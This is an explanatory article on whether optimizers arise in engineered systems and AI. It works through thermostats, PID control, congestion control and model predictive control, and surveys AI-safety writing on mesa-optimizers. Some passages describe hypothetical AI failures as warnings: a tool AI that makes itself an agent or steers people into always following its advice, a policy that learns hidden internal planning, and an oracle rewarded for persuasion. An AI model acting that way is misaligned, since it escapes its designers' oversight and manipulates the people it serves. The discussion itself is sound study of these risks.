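# Bounded controllers and embedded optimizers: where to draw the line

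## The claim that good solutions contain optimizers, and the argument from engineering against it

In engineering and computer science, an optimizer is a procedure or device that looks for the best available answer to a problem, or that pushes some quantity towards a chosen value. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) use the word for a part of a machine that pursues a goal and may do so in ways its makers never intended. Several of them think such parts are hard to keep out, because the best solutions to open-ended problems tend to include an optimizer even when nobody asked for one. This is the optimizer-containing claim.

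The history of engineering suggests an objection. Engineers have solved hard problems for centuries with bridges, canals, engines and power grids, and hardly anyone would say a bridge pursues a goal. If hard problems call for optimizers, engineers should have run into them long ago. But engineers also build many thermostats, autopilots and route planners, and writers disagree about which of these are optimizers.

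### Basic terms

A controller is a device that steers some part of its surroundings. The float valve in a toilet cistern is a simple example. As the water rises, the float lifts and closes the inlet. The valve is a *bounded* controller because it steers one variable (the water level) through one actuator (the valve), within limits its designer set.

A policy is a rule that specifies what to do in each situation. "Take an umbrella if rain is forecast, otherwise leave it at home" is a policy. Following the rule takes very little thought, even if someone thought hard to come up with it.

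An objective function gives each candidate or outcome a score to raise or lower. For a driver comparing routes by travel time, the score is the number of minutes each route takes. In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) describes an optimization problem as an objective function together with a feasible region, which is the set of candidates the answer must come from. For the driver, that set is every route open to cars.

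An open-ended problem has a goal but no fixed means, no fixed list of situations to handle and no stopping point. Keeping an ageing parent well and living at home is an example, because nobody can list in advance the illnesses, broken boilers and missed appointments that will come up, and the job has no set end.

### Why some writers expect optimizers

Arbital's *Advanced nonagent*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, describes a standard agent as one that observes the world, builds a model from its observations, uses the model to forecast the effects of possible actions, chooses an action by scoring those effects, and carries it out. An "advanced nonagent" would be a powerful program that performs only some of these steps. People propose such programs hoping to keep the useful abilities and lose the dangerous ones.

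One proposal is an oracle that only writes plans for people to carry out. Let U be the score of an outcome and π₀ the plan. An ordinary agent whose only action is to output a plan picks the one with the highest E[U | do(π₀)], the expected score given that it outputs π₀. This score depends on how likely people are to follow the plan, so being persuasive can raise it. The proposed oracle instead picks the plan with the highest E[U | do(π₀), HumansObeyPlan], which assumes that people follow the plan, so persuading them doesn't raise the score. This removes one danger, but the oracle still chooses the plan with the highest expected score.

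Other proposals leave planning out of the design, but Arbital describes how it might come back. Suppose that developers use reinforcement learning, a training method that strengthens whatever behaviour earned high rewards, and that they train over a very general class of policies. The policies with the highest rewards might forecast consequences internally and choose actions based on them. The developers' diagram of the system would show no planner, because the planning would happen inside the policy. A program that imitates people might also come to plan, since people plan and a close enough copy of their output may require a copy of their planning. The article offers these hypothetical failures as warnings to designers and reports no trained system in which they happened.

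Veedrac's *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) tells a story in which a text predictor outputs a planner. The predictor has no wants, no memory between queries and no capacity for more than about ten seconds' worth of human thought at a time. Its user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, it answers with a short program that queries the same predictor for a list of ideas, queries it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs whatever code comes back. Veedrac counts this program as an agent because it has a stated goal and a small routine for pursuing it. The predictor produced the program because it was a good answer to the question and training had made the predictor capable of good answers, not because of a hidden motive. The story is fiction and doesn't show how often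 a real system would respond this way, but it does establish that a system without goals can output something that has one.

Stuart Armstrong (2014), in *Tools want to become agents*, had reached a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. He considers a "tool AI", a system that only advises, which is asked to find the best plan for some goal within its owner's resources. The best plan will use those resources as effectively as possible, and they include the AI itself, which may be the most capable of them. So for almost any goal, a very good plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The plan need not do this explicitly. It might just arrange for people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice. In what is evidently his own reply under the post, Armstrong accepts that the reasoning holds in a toy setting and that the real question is how far it generalizes.

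The broadest version of the claim comes from the researcher John Wentworth, in a conversation that the blogger Raemon paraphrased in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022). Wentworth considers a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. He expects most of the workable plans to involve acquiring resources and what he calls consequentialism, which means choosing actions by their forecast consequences. He expects this because choosing by consequences is a fairly simple procedure that helps with nearly any goal, so whatever achieves goals efficiently tends to approximate it. On this account, the difficulty lies in the plans themselves, regardless of who or what reads the list, so an honest oracle would not remove it. Nobody has such a list, so Wentworth's claim about what it would contain is an intuition.

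A commenter under the post, apparently the AI researcher Richard Ngo, tested that intuition by replacing "cure cancer" with beating a chess grandmaster, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, founding a billion-dollar company, and so on up to taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same form each time but clearly fails for chess, so its defenders need to explain why it would hold for cancer. Another commenter answered that chess programs do search through moves and evaluate the results. Both comments are correct, because Ngo was asking whether the task requires a dangerous agent, while the reply was about whether the program searches. It is easy to confuse these two questions when arguing about "optimizers".

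In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that systems which act will outcompete systems which only advise. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, no improvement to the software can make the whole more than twice as fast, so the firm has a reason to remove the overseer. Acting also helps a system learn, because it can choose which data to study and how long to spend on each problem. Most of this concerns which products will sell. But Gwern also expects any sufficiently intelligent advisory system to have search processes and planners built into it, which bears directly on the claim that good solutions contain optimizers.

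Arbital and part of Gwern's case place the optimizer inside the machine that produces the answer, while for Veedrac, Armstrong and Wentworth it can be in the answer itself, or in whatever people build by following it. The claim is restricted to open-ended problems because not every problem calls for an optimizer. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) gives the example of tic-tac-toe, which simple rules can play perfectly, so training a program to play it gives no reason to expect an optimizer inside the result. Human survival on the savanna, however, does seem to have benefited from one. Machine-learning researchers have a further reason to expect optimizers, known as the compression argument, which is that a search procedure can be a more compact way to store a complicated policy than writing the policy out in full.

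### The argument from engineering

The objection has three steps:

1. If the best solutions to open-ended problems tended to contain optimizers, good engineering would be full of optimizers.
2. Good engineering is not full of optimizers.
3. So it is doubtful that the best solutions to open-ended problems tend to contain optimizers.

The argument concludes that the claim is doubtful rather than false because the claim describes a tendency, which can have exceptions. But a tendency is hard to defend when most of the record consists of exceptions. A defender of the claim can dispute step 1 by replying that engineers mostly work on problems that somebody has already narrowed, or step 2 by pointing to machines that do optimize.

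This three-step form is a reconstruction. None of the authors below states the whole argument, though each supplies some of the material for it.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell whom Gwern quotes at length, comes closest to the second premise. His example is Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores each by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one for the user to accept or ignore. Karnofsky distinguishes tools from agents. Both calculate which action would maximize some parameter, but an agent then executes that action, while a tool summarizes the calculation for a person to read. He adds that every software application he knows of works essentially like Google Maps, or can easily be set up to do so. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, also identified Google Maps as Karnofsky's archetypal case. Karnofsky's observation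 about software supports the claim that little of it is an agent, but his example fits the argument from engineering poorly, because tools and agents both compare candidates by score, which many people would call optimization.

In a comment on Armstrong's post, one reader gives a shorter list of tools that reliably do not turn into agents, consisting of hammers, digital watches, repair manuals and compilers. The reader also asks whether a tool would start to look like an agent at some level of complexity, and does not conclude that the claim is false.

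K. Eric Drexler, then at the University of Oxford, gives the fullest treatment of engineering as a model for AI in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). A table in it lists reproductive fitness as the measure of success for organisms and fitness for purpose as the measure for engineered systems, and describes agency directed at the wider world as "necessary" for organisms but "optional" for engineered systems. Drexler also denies that optimizing a product harder makes it more like an agent. He argues that abilities a task does not need use resources, so a design process that economizes removes them. This is why a race car cannot carry a busload of passengers, a bus will never set a land speed record, and a well-optimized translation program will never plan a route for a vehicle.

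Drexler limits this point to bounded tasks, while the claim that good solutions contain optimizers is about open-ended ones, so he contradicts Veedrac less than he seems to when Veedrac says that strong optimization brings agents within reach. The disagreement is over whether people can break an open-ended problem into bounded pieces. Drexler thinks they usually can, and he uses the same example as Wentworth, cancer research. He describes biomedical research as many separate activities, such as developing techniques, running experiments, modelling biological systems and allocating money, and says separate systems could automate each of them under human oversight. In a later essay on "open agencies" (2023), Drexler describes a similar division of work for building a factory or developing a drug. Some models would propose plans, others would criticize them, and agents with budgets and schedules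 would carry out the pieces.

Drexler's sketch of engineering design bears on the second premise because at its core is a search, a cycle that formulates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the objectives. The search happens during design, so a finished bridge contains no search even though its designers may have compared hundreds of alternatives. Anyone who counts optimizers in engineering therefore has to say whether they are counting only the products or also the process that made them. Drexler also grants that evolution produced powerful agents from lesser systems, and he calls the unintended emergence of agent-like behaviour in AI a real concern.

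Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, adds that a machine can reliably serve a goal without being much of an optimizer. She imagines a house-tidying robot made of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north", which a designer could arrange so that the house ends up tidy. The robot would not find strange new ways to tidy, and we should not expect it to cope with novel circumstances. Grace doubts that economic incentives favour full optimizers over such "weak pseudo-agents", partly because buyers dislike side effects. As anecdotal evidence, she says that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. She argues from incentives and concepts and does not appeal to the record of past engineering.

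### What a thermostat does to the second premise

A wall thermostat has a sensor and a set temperature, say 20 degrees. It switches the heating on when the room is colder than that and off when the room is warm enough. If the boiler is strong enough, the room ends up near 20 degrees whether it starts at 12 or 17, even if someone leaves a window ajar.

An answer in the discussion thread *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?* acknowledges that the boundary is an open research question and offers a rough test: something is more optimizer-like the more successfully it converges on a target, whatever the starting conditions and obstacles. A thermostat passes this test at least modestly, as do ovens, refrigerators, cruise control in cars and cistern valves. If "optimizer" is used in this sense, the second premise is false, because engineering has long been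 full of optimizers.

Ivan Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, instead tests for search, a process that evaluates a number of candidates before returning the best one (the researcher Abram Demski calls this "selection", as opposed to "control"). A route-finding algorithm is a central example. The thermostat is Vendrov's central counterexample, since it has one fixed rule and never compares alternatives. If optimizers have to search, the oven, the refrigerator and the cistern valve aren't optimizers either. Suppose most engineered systems resemble the thermostat. The second premise is then true if "optimizer" means a thing that searches and false if it means a thing that converges on a target, and facts about thermostats can't settle which meaning to use.

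Search and convergence do not exhaust the possibilities. Grace places the thermostat at one end of a spectrum and imagines improving it step by step. A better version also controls the windows, and a far more ambitious one upgrades the house, buys research and builds a mining empire, all to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The target never changes along the way, but the range of things the system acts on grows enormously, and so does its ability to find new means. Four definitions cover these different ways of drawing the line:

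- Under the feedback definition, a system is an optimizer if it drives its surroundings to a target from many starting points and despite disturbances.
- Under the search definition, it is an optimizer if it searches internally for candidates that score well on an objective represented within it.
- Under the reach definition, it is an optimizer only if its objective concerns the outside world, covers much of it and looks far ahead.
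- Under the adaptation definition, it is an optimizer if it would change its behaviour appropriately were the effects of its actions to change.

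## Thermostats and PID loops: correction by feedback

### A thermostat with a dead band

A thermostat that switched the heating at exactly 20 degrees would turn it on and off constantly, because a room's temperature always drifts a little. Thermostats therefore use two thresholds. The heating might come on at 19.5 degrees and go off at 20.5, for example. Between these thresholds, in the dead band, the thermostat leaves the heating as it is. At 20 degrees the boiler may be on or off, depending on which threshold the room crossed last, and this is all the device needs to store.

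On a cold morning the room starts at 17 degrees and the boiler fires. At 20.5 the thermostat cuts it off, but the radiators are still hot and the room overshoots to perhaps 21. It then cools through the dead band, and at 19.5 the boiler fires again. The temperature cycles all day because the thermostat has only two outputs, full heat and no heat, and holding the room at 20 takes an amount in between.

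### What the three PID terms do

A PID controller, the most common kind in industry, can set the heat to any level in between. The initials stand for proportional, integral and derivative, after the three terms in its formula:

u = Kp·e + Ki∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

The error e is the target minus the measured value, and u is the control signal, such as the power sent to a heater. Kp, Ki and Kd are gains, numbers an engineer normally sets once, though some controllers adjust their own. The proportional term depends on the present error, the integral term on past errors, and the derivative term on a prediction of future error made by extending the current trend in a straight line (Åström and Hägglund, 2019).

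With the proportional term alone, the heater's power depends on how far the room is below its target, and falls to zero at the target. A room that leaks heat needs some power all the time, so it settles below the target. *PID Control*, a textbook chapter by the same two engineers, simulates a simple process under proportional control. With a gain of 1, the output stops halfway to the target. A gain of 5 cuts the shortfall to a sixth of the distance, but the output swings back and forth more before it settles, because the process takes time to respond to each correction. A high enough gain usually makes the loop unstable.

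The integral term removes the shortfall by adding up the error over time. If the room stayed at 19 degrees with a target of 20, the total would keep growing and the power would keep rising, which would warm the room. The loop can settle only where the error is zero. Operators of early controllers had to remove the shortfall by hand, with an adjustment called the reset, and manufacturers sold the integral term as "automatic reset".

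The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing. If the room is one degree short of the target but warming quickly, the term reduces the heat before the room reaches the target. It can help a great deal in systems that tend to vibrate. One such system in *PID Control* took about 1,500 seconds to settle without the derivative term and about two seconds with it. But the term also magnifies noise. If a measurement carries a ripple a hundredth the size of the real signal and a hundred times as fast, the ripple's rate of change is as large as the signal's. In an account of oven control, the University of Exeter warns that a noisy sensor can make the heater's power fluctuate wildly, and suggests setting the derivative term to zero in that case.

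The integral term can also fail through windup, which happens when the equipment reaches its limits. Suppose that on a freezing night someone sets the target to 25 degrees, but the boiler at full power can only bring the room to 22. The error stays at three degrees all evening, and the running total keeps growing. At midnight the person lowers the target to 20. The room is now too warm, but the boiler stays at full power until enough negative error has built up to cancel much of the evening's total. A common fix is to stop adding to the total while the equipment is at its limit. According to *PID Control*, the makers of early controllers knew several fixes but often kept them as trade secrets, and engineers had to rediscover the problem when they moved to digital controllers.

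Long delays cause trouble for all three terms. Someone who finds a shower cold may turn up the heat two or three times before the first hot water arrives, and then get scalded. A PID controller overcorrects in the same way unless an engineer tunes it to respond very slowly. The derivative term helps little, because the recent temperature trend doesn't reflect the hot water already in the pipe. Engineers therefore use controllers like the Smith predictor, which contains a model of the process and its delay. In the chapter's example, it follows changes of target much better than a controller with only the proportional and integral terms, but its advantage in handling outside disturbances is smaller.

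### Integral action is gradient descent on the real plant

For a simple enough process, the integral term carries out gradient descent step by step, even though the controller doesn't look like an optimization algorithm.

Control engineers call whatever a controller acts on the plant. Take a static plant, one whose output responds at once and in proportion to its input, so that y = g·u. Let r be the target and let the cost be half the squared error, C = ½(r − g·u)². Gradient descent lowers a cost by repeatedly moving u against the slope of C. The slope is −g·(r − g·u), which is −g·e, so with a step size α each step of gradient descent is

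u ← u + α·g·e

A controller with only the integral term adds a multiple of the current error to its running total at every step:

u ← u + Ki·e

These are the same rule whenever Ki = α·g. With g = 2, Ki = 0.25, a target of 20 and u starting at 0, the first steps are:

| Step | Control signal u | Output y = 2u | Error e = 20 − y | Cost ½e² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 200 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
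| 2 | 7.5 | 15 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 17.5 | 2.5 | 3.125 |

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − g·Ki, which here is one half. If the engineer sets Ki to 1 instead, the factor is −1 and the output jumps between 0 and 40 forever. Gradient descent oscillates in the same way when its steps are too long.

The controller stores the target, the gain and the current value of u. It does not store the cost function, calculate a slope or compare one value of u with another. It applies u to the real heater and uses the plant's measured temperature to get the error.

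Integral control can correct for disturbances that a calculation made in advance would miss. Suppose an open window lowers the output by 4, so that y = 2u − 4. Solving the original equation gives u = 10, which would leave the room at 16. The integral controller keeps raising u until the room reaches 20, at u = 12, without needing any information about the window.

Hauswirth, Bolognani and colleagues (2021), in *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers*, derive a much more general version. Their plant can be any stable process whose settled output depends smoothly on its input, and the cost can be any smooth function of the output. The controller needs the slope of the cost and the sensitivity of the output to the input, but not the full relation between input and output or the size of a constant disturbance. If that relation is a straight line and the cost is half the squared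 error, the controller reduces to the integral controller.

The match is exact only if the plant settles instantly, which real rooms do not do. Hauswirth and colleagues illustrate this with a cost that has two lowest points, at 1 and −1, and a plant that oscillates before settling. From the same starting point, gradient descent arrives at 1, while the loop through the plant ends at 1, ends at −1 or diverges, depending on the gain. An integral controller behaves very nearly like gradient descent if it is slow relative to the plant, but may not if it is fast.

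Engineers now use the connection deliberately. *Timescale Separation Through the Lens of Operator Theory* (2026) describes the field of feedback optimization, in which a controller steers a plant towards the operating point that minimizes a chosen objective, without a formula for where the plant will settle. Conversely, *Tannenbaum's gain-margin optimization meets Polyak's heavy-ball algorithm* (2024) writes gradient descent as a feedback loop. The algorithm converges exactly when the loop is stable, and designing a better algorithm means designing a better controller.

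So the fact that an integral controller runs no optimization algorithm doesn't show that it isn't optimizing. A sceptic could still point out that the controller never considers an option without acting on it, since it used every value of u in the table to heat a real room.

### Congestion control on the internet

The integral controller has a built-in target, but Internet congestion control shows that a large system can solve an optimization problem that none of its parts represents.

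When too many computers send data over the same link, queues build up and the link drops packets. No central controller assigns each connection its share. Hauswirth and colleagues describe the standard mathematical model, which builds on work by Kelly and others from 1998. Each link has a "price", a measure of congestion such as the queueing delay or the fraction of packets lost. The price rises while traffic exceeds the link's capacity and falls while there is room to spare, but never below zero. Each sender estimates the total price along its path from delays and losses, and slows down when that total is high. Both rules are simple feedback and use only local information.

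If each connection's cost is a strictly convex function of its rate (roughly, the cost curve bends upwards everywhere), the rates in the model converge to the values that minimize the total cost of all connections without overloading any link.

For example, one long connection might use two links in a row, each with a capacity of 10 megabits per second, while each link also carries one short connection. If the utility of a connection is the logarithm of its rate, an extra megabit matters more to a slow connection than to a fast one. The local rules then settle at about 3.3 megabits per second for the long connection and 6.7 for each short one. The long connection gets half as much because it uses capacity on both links. A planner with a complete map of the network would calculate the same rates by maximizing total utility, but the senders reach them without a map or a count of the other senders.

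In the model, the network solves an optimization problem that no single computer contains. Researchers reverse-engineered the cost functions from existing protocols by working out which functions would make the protocols' behaviour optimal. A cost function inferred this way describes the behaviour but does not cause it, so it is weaker evidence of an optimizer than an objective that a designer wrote down and a machine uses. The survey gives a similar analysis of power grids, where the control loops that restore the grid's frequency can be shown algebraically to follow a standard algorithm for a constrained cost-minimization problem.

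### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control*, Demski argues that people use "optimization" for two quite different kinds of process. One is selection, or searching among candidates. His example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that might try thousands of settings for a neural network and output only the best, so a bad setting wastes only time. The other is control, in which the process can't try out its options before acting. A heat-seeking missile takes one path through the air, every turn affects which turns are still possible, and the full result is clear only when it hits or misses.

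The difference affects how an observer can measure an optimizer's strength. For a selection process, the observer can compare the chosen candidate with one drawn at random from the same set. For a missile, the observer has to decide which imaginary flights to compare with the actual one. The observer may also have to infer the goal, since the controller may not contain a statement of it.

Demski then sets out a ladder of examples:

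- A bottle cap does one job, perhaps very well, but has no meaningful sensors or actuators.
- A thermostat has both. Real thermostats also store the target temperature, though a more complicated device of this kind might not store its target in any one place.
- A living plant resembles a very complex thermostat. It has no obvious stored target, but it achieves complicated results in complicated surroundings.
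- A guided missile can also keep a simple model of the world to track its target. Demski suspects that it steers by fixed formulas instead of searching, but says he isn't sure about real missiles.
- A chess program is a controller, because every move in a game counts, but it picks each move by search, so it carries out control by means of selection.

The search definition admits only the chess program. Demski thinks this may leave out too much, because things start to look like agents somewhere below that level. A powerful controller with no internal search could still push the world hard in a bad direction, although he would not expect it to plan a betrayal. He also says internal search is the best known way to build very powerful controllers. If so, we can infer little from a record full of thermostats about what harder control problems require.

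Demski does not claim to have found a precise boundary, and he gives counterexamples to each of his attempts. The first is that feedback on each candidate is perfect in selection but not in control. But common search algorithms work with noisy feedback, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. The second is that earlier choices change later ones only in control. A counterexample is a gambler choosing among slot machines with fixed odds, who wins or loses real money on each pull without changing the odds. Demski prefers a third version, in which only the final output of selection matters, while every step of control matters. Evolution by natural selection does not fit this version well, because it is plainly selection but runs continuously on living creatures. He ends by suggesting that the two words may describe ways of analysing a system as much as kinds of system,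 and says he is still somewhat confused.

The integral controller supports his suspicion. Connected to a real heater, it is a control process, because each value of u changes the room. If the same controller instead runs on a simulated room until the simulated temperature settles, and sends only the final value of u to the real heater, the intermediate values become trials that don't affect the real room. The whole arrangement then looks like selection. The rule inside the controller is the same in both cases, so inspecting the controller alone would not reveal whether its intermediate steps affect a real room.

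### The bottle cap objection

Optimization can also be defined by a system's effects rather than its internals. Under one family of such definitions, a system optimizes for a goal if the goal is better achieved than it would be if the system were missing or its parts were scrambled. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Daniel Filan returns to his earlier argument against these definitions, which uses the bottle cap. Without the cap the water would spill or evaporate, so the cap would count as an optimizer of water in the bottle. But the cap is just a rigid piece of plastic, and whoever designed it did the optimizing. Filan's other example is his liver. Without it he would die and earn nothing, but it would be strange to say that his liver works to maximize his bank balance.

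Filan later found a case where the definition fails in the opposite direction. Suppose he is playing the board game Go well by imagining the results of various moves. Without his knowledge, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him, ready to take over if he plays badly or disappears. Removing Filan would make his side more likely to win, so the definition implies that he isn't optimizing for a win, although he obviously is. A commenter replied that if the goal is for that side to win by any means, failing to hand over to the master is poor optimization, and Filan's real goal was probably to win by himself. That reply saves the definition only if we can tell which goal he had, but the definition was supposed to rely on effects alone.

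Filan concludes from the bottle cap and liver examples that a good definition must refer to what goes on inside a system. Ideally, it would let someone tell from a program's code whether the program optimizes, without running it. He says he doesn't have such a definition. A less drastic fix is to keep judging systems by their behaviour, but test whether they correct for disturbances. Removing a thermostat or a bottle cap makes a difference, but only the thermostat restores the temperature after a disturbance.

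### Flint's optimizing systems

Flint's "The ground of optimization" develops this repair. He defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, even if something perturbs it along the way. A ball in a valley is a weak example. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, even if someone knocks it. Billiard balls are not an example, because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest. The bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but doesn't bring back water that is outside, so it fails the definition because its basin is no larger than its target.

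For heating, the system is the room together with the thermostat, the boiler, its fuel and the weather outside. The target set contains the configurations in which the room is close to 20 degrees. The basin contains every configuration from which the room will get there, perhaps all those with a starting temperature between 5 and 30 on an ordinary winter's day. Opening a window or lighting the oven is a perturbation from which the temperature recovers. A heatwave takes the system out of the basin, because the thermostat can switch the boiler off but cannot cool the room. So does a night so cold that the boiler cannot keep the room warm enough even at full power, or cutting the wire to the boiler.

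The definition classes all of this together as an optimizing system. It does not say that the thermostat is an optimizer, and Flint thinks we should often stop asking which part is the optimizer. In reply to the liver example, he says that a person earning money in an economy is an optimizing system that includes a liver. He compares asking whether the liver does the optimizing to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

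This is a problem for the argument from engineering, which is about whether machines *contain* optimizers as parts. Flint offers a way to identify the part in some cases. He rates systems by their "duality", the extent to which we can separate what does the optimizing from what it acts on. A heated room rates fairly high, since it recovers from a change in the air but not from a cut wire. A tree rates low, because it can regrow from a stump and no part of it controls the rest. The feedback definition therefore needs both a system that returns to a target and an identifiable device in it that causes the return.

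Without the second condition, the definition is too broad. Commenters pointed out that a metal bar whose temperature evens out seems to qualify. An unheated room seems to qualify too, because it drifts to the outdoor temperature from any starting point and returns to it after any disturbance. Flint accepts that optimization comes in degrees, and another of his measures helps distinguish the heated room from the unheated one. He calls a system "retargetable" if a tiny change would give it a different target. Turning a dial sends the heated room to 22 degrees, while the unheated room has no comparable dial.

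Another commenter objected that the definition also excludes some things that ordinarily count as optimization. For example, a program can minimize a function by deriving a formula for its slope and solving algebraically for the point where the slope is zero. It finds the best answer in one pass, without improving on earlier guesses. If someone corrupts a number halfway through, the program gives a wrong answer. It has no tendency to recover, which is the central feature of an optimizing system under the definition.

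Flint conceded that his definition doesn't match the usual meaning of the word here. He added that one-pass methods are rare in practice, because numerical software mostly relies on repeated improvement, even to solve equations. This overstates the case, since standard software routinely solves sets of linear equations by direct elimination. The commenter replied that the repeated improvement often happens in a smaller problem inside the main one, so the program isn't improving its guesses about the question it was asked. Flint's main reply was that he cares about processes that keep driving the world towards a target despite interference, because he thinks these are central to AI and agency, and that "optimizing system" may not be quite the right name for them. That is a reasonable choice of subject, but his definition alone isn't enough to identify which machines are optimizers in the sense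 that matters to the argument from engineering. For example, it excludes a one-pass solver that draws up a harmful plan but includes a refrigerator when considered as part of a kitchen.

### Does regulation require an internal model?

An agent of the kind Arbital describes needs a model of the world to forecast the effects of its actions. If every successful regulator had to contain a model, even a thermostat would have one of the main ingredients of such an agent. A famous theorem appears to imply that every successful regulator must contain one. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published it in 1970 in a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". By a model they meant, roughly, something that behaves like a simplified copy of the thing it regulates. They concluded that designers of regulators should always begin by building a model.

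Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, explain that the theorem does not prove the claim in its title. It covers only good regulators that are not, in the original paper's phrase, "unnecessarily complex". John Baez and Wentworth had made this criticism in earlier blog posts. Artificial life researchers have also built many simple simulated creatures and robots that do their tasks with no apparent internal model.

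Virgo and colleagues prove a replacement theorem that covers every good regulator by changing what it means to have a model. They describe a device and its surroundings as two machines that exchange actions and sensor readings in steps. An observer decides which joint states count as good. The device is a good regulator if some non-empty collection of good joint states is closed, meaning that once the device and its surroundings enter it, they never leave. The observer can then use this collection to assign the device a "belief" in each state, namely that the surroundings are in one of the conditions the collection pairs with that state. The theorem shows that these beliefs always change consistently with new readings, as a careful reasoner would rule possibilities in and out, except that the device may forget things the reasoner would remember.

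In a toy example, the temperature rises by one degree per step when the heating is on and falls by one when it is off. The thermostat switches the heating on at 19 and off at 21, and leaves it unchanged at 20. The good temperatures are 19, 20 and 21. The closed collection is "on at 19", "on at 20", "off at 21" and "off at 20", since each of these leads to another. An observer can say that the thermostat "believes" the room is at 19 or 20 whenever the heating is on, and at 20 or 21 whenever it is off. Both beliefs are true and update correctly, even though the "model" consists only of a two-position switch.

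The same reasoning attributes a model to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so its single belief, that the door is in one of the acceptable positions, never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept this and call such models trivial. They put a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, at the other extreme. They also stress that the beliefs belong partly to the observer, who chooses the device's boundary, goal and set of states. They reject the advice that designers must start with a model.

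An integral controller carries information about its surroundings in a limited sense. When the window was open, its running total settled at 12 instead of 10, and anyone who knew the plant could infer from that number that something was cooling the room by four degrees. But the controller cannot use the number to predict what would happen if it tried a different setting, which is what a planner needs a model for.

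## Internal search: predictive controllers and their precomputed equivalents

### A definition based on internal structure

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) proposed the search definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. The definition requires both an internal search and an objective function that is "explicitly represented within the system". The senders in the model of Internet congestion have neither.

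Hubinger and colleagues insist that the definition concerns the algorithm a system physically runs, not how its inputs relate to its outputs. They too rule out the bottle cap, along with image classifiers. Training optimizes a classifier to make few errors, but the classifier itself does not, in general, optimize anything.

Hubinger and colleagues look inside the system because an observer can describe any behaviour as the pursuit of some objective. For example, a brick perfectly maximizes a score that is 1 when it does whatever bricks do and 0 otherwise, but we learn nothing about the brick from this description. A system that contains a search chooses its outputs for their score, so it is more likely to push the world consistently in one direction, even in situations its designers never considered. Hubinger and colleagues treat this as an assumption, and say in a footnote that it is unclear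 whether search is necessary or sufficient for such consistent behaviour.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" is about machine learning, and it introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained model that is itself an optimizer. But its definition of an optimizer applies equally well to machines that engineers design by hand, and it is much easier to check whether those machines meet it.

### Model predictive control, one step at a time

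Model predictive control (MPC) is the clearest example of a controller that searches. Suppose that the water in a tank is x centimetres above its target level. Once a minute a pump can raise or lower the level by up to one centimetre. Let u be the change the pump makes, so that u = −1 means pumping out as much as possible. The controller's model of the tank is

x⁺ = x + u

where x⁺ is the level a minute later. Its cost function is u² + (x + u)². The u² penalizes pumping, and the other term penalizes whatever distance from the target remains afterwards. The controller then goes through the same cycle every minute:

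1. It measures the level. Suppose that x = 1.
2. It uses the model to predict where a candidate u would leave the water, namely at 1 + u.
3. It solves for the u between −1 and 1 with the lowest cost.
4. It applies that u to the pump. If the plan covers several minutes, it applies only the first minute's move.
5. A minute later it measures again and makes a new plan, which now reaches one minute further into the future.

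The simplest way to carry out step 3 is to try a list of candidates:

| Candidate u | Cost when x = 1 | Cost when x = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 10 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 20.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 26 |

The best move is −0.5 when the level is 1 and −1 when it is 4. Practical solvers don't work through a fixed list of moves. Some use gradient descent on the cost, whose slope here is 4u + 2x. With a step size of one eighth and a first guess of 0, the next guesses for x = 1 are −0.25, −0.375 and −0.4375, and they converge to −0.5. For x = 4, the first step reaches −1, and the limit prevents later steps from going lower.

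These candidates exist only in the computer, and the pump moves only once. In Demski's terms, the device uses selection to carry out control, as a chess program does. It also stores its cost function, so it meets both conditions of the search definition.

The repeated measurement in step 5 makes MPC a form of feedback. From a level of 1, the model predicts 0.5 a minute later. If rain adds 0.3, the sensor reads 0.8, and the next plan starts from there with a move of −0.4. A controller that calculated one long plan and followed it without measuring again would not correct for the rain.

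A longer horizon can change the first move. If the cost adds up both terms over two minutes instead of one, the best first move at x = 1 is −0.6. Pumping harder now is worthwhile because a lower level reduces the cost in both minutes. With ten minutes, the best first move is about −0.62, and looking further ahead makes almost no difference. Like this example, most practical MPC uses a linear model, a quadratic cost and fixed limits, but with more variables. Together these form a quadratic program, which standard software solves reliably.

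### The same controller without the search

The one-minute problem also has a solution on paper. The slope 4u + 2x is zero when u = −x/2. If that value lies outside the pump's limits, the best allowed move is the nearest limit, because the cost curve is a parabola. So the answer for every level is:

- u = 1 if x is below −2
- u = −x/2 if x is between −2 and 2
- u = −1 if x is above 2

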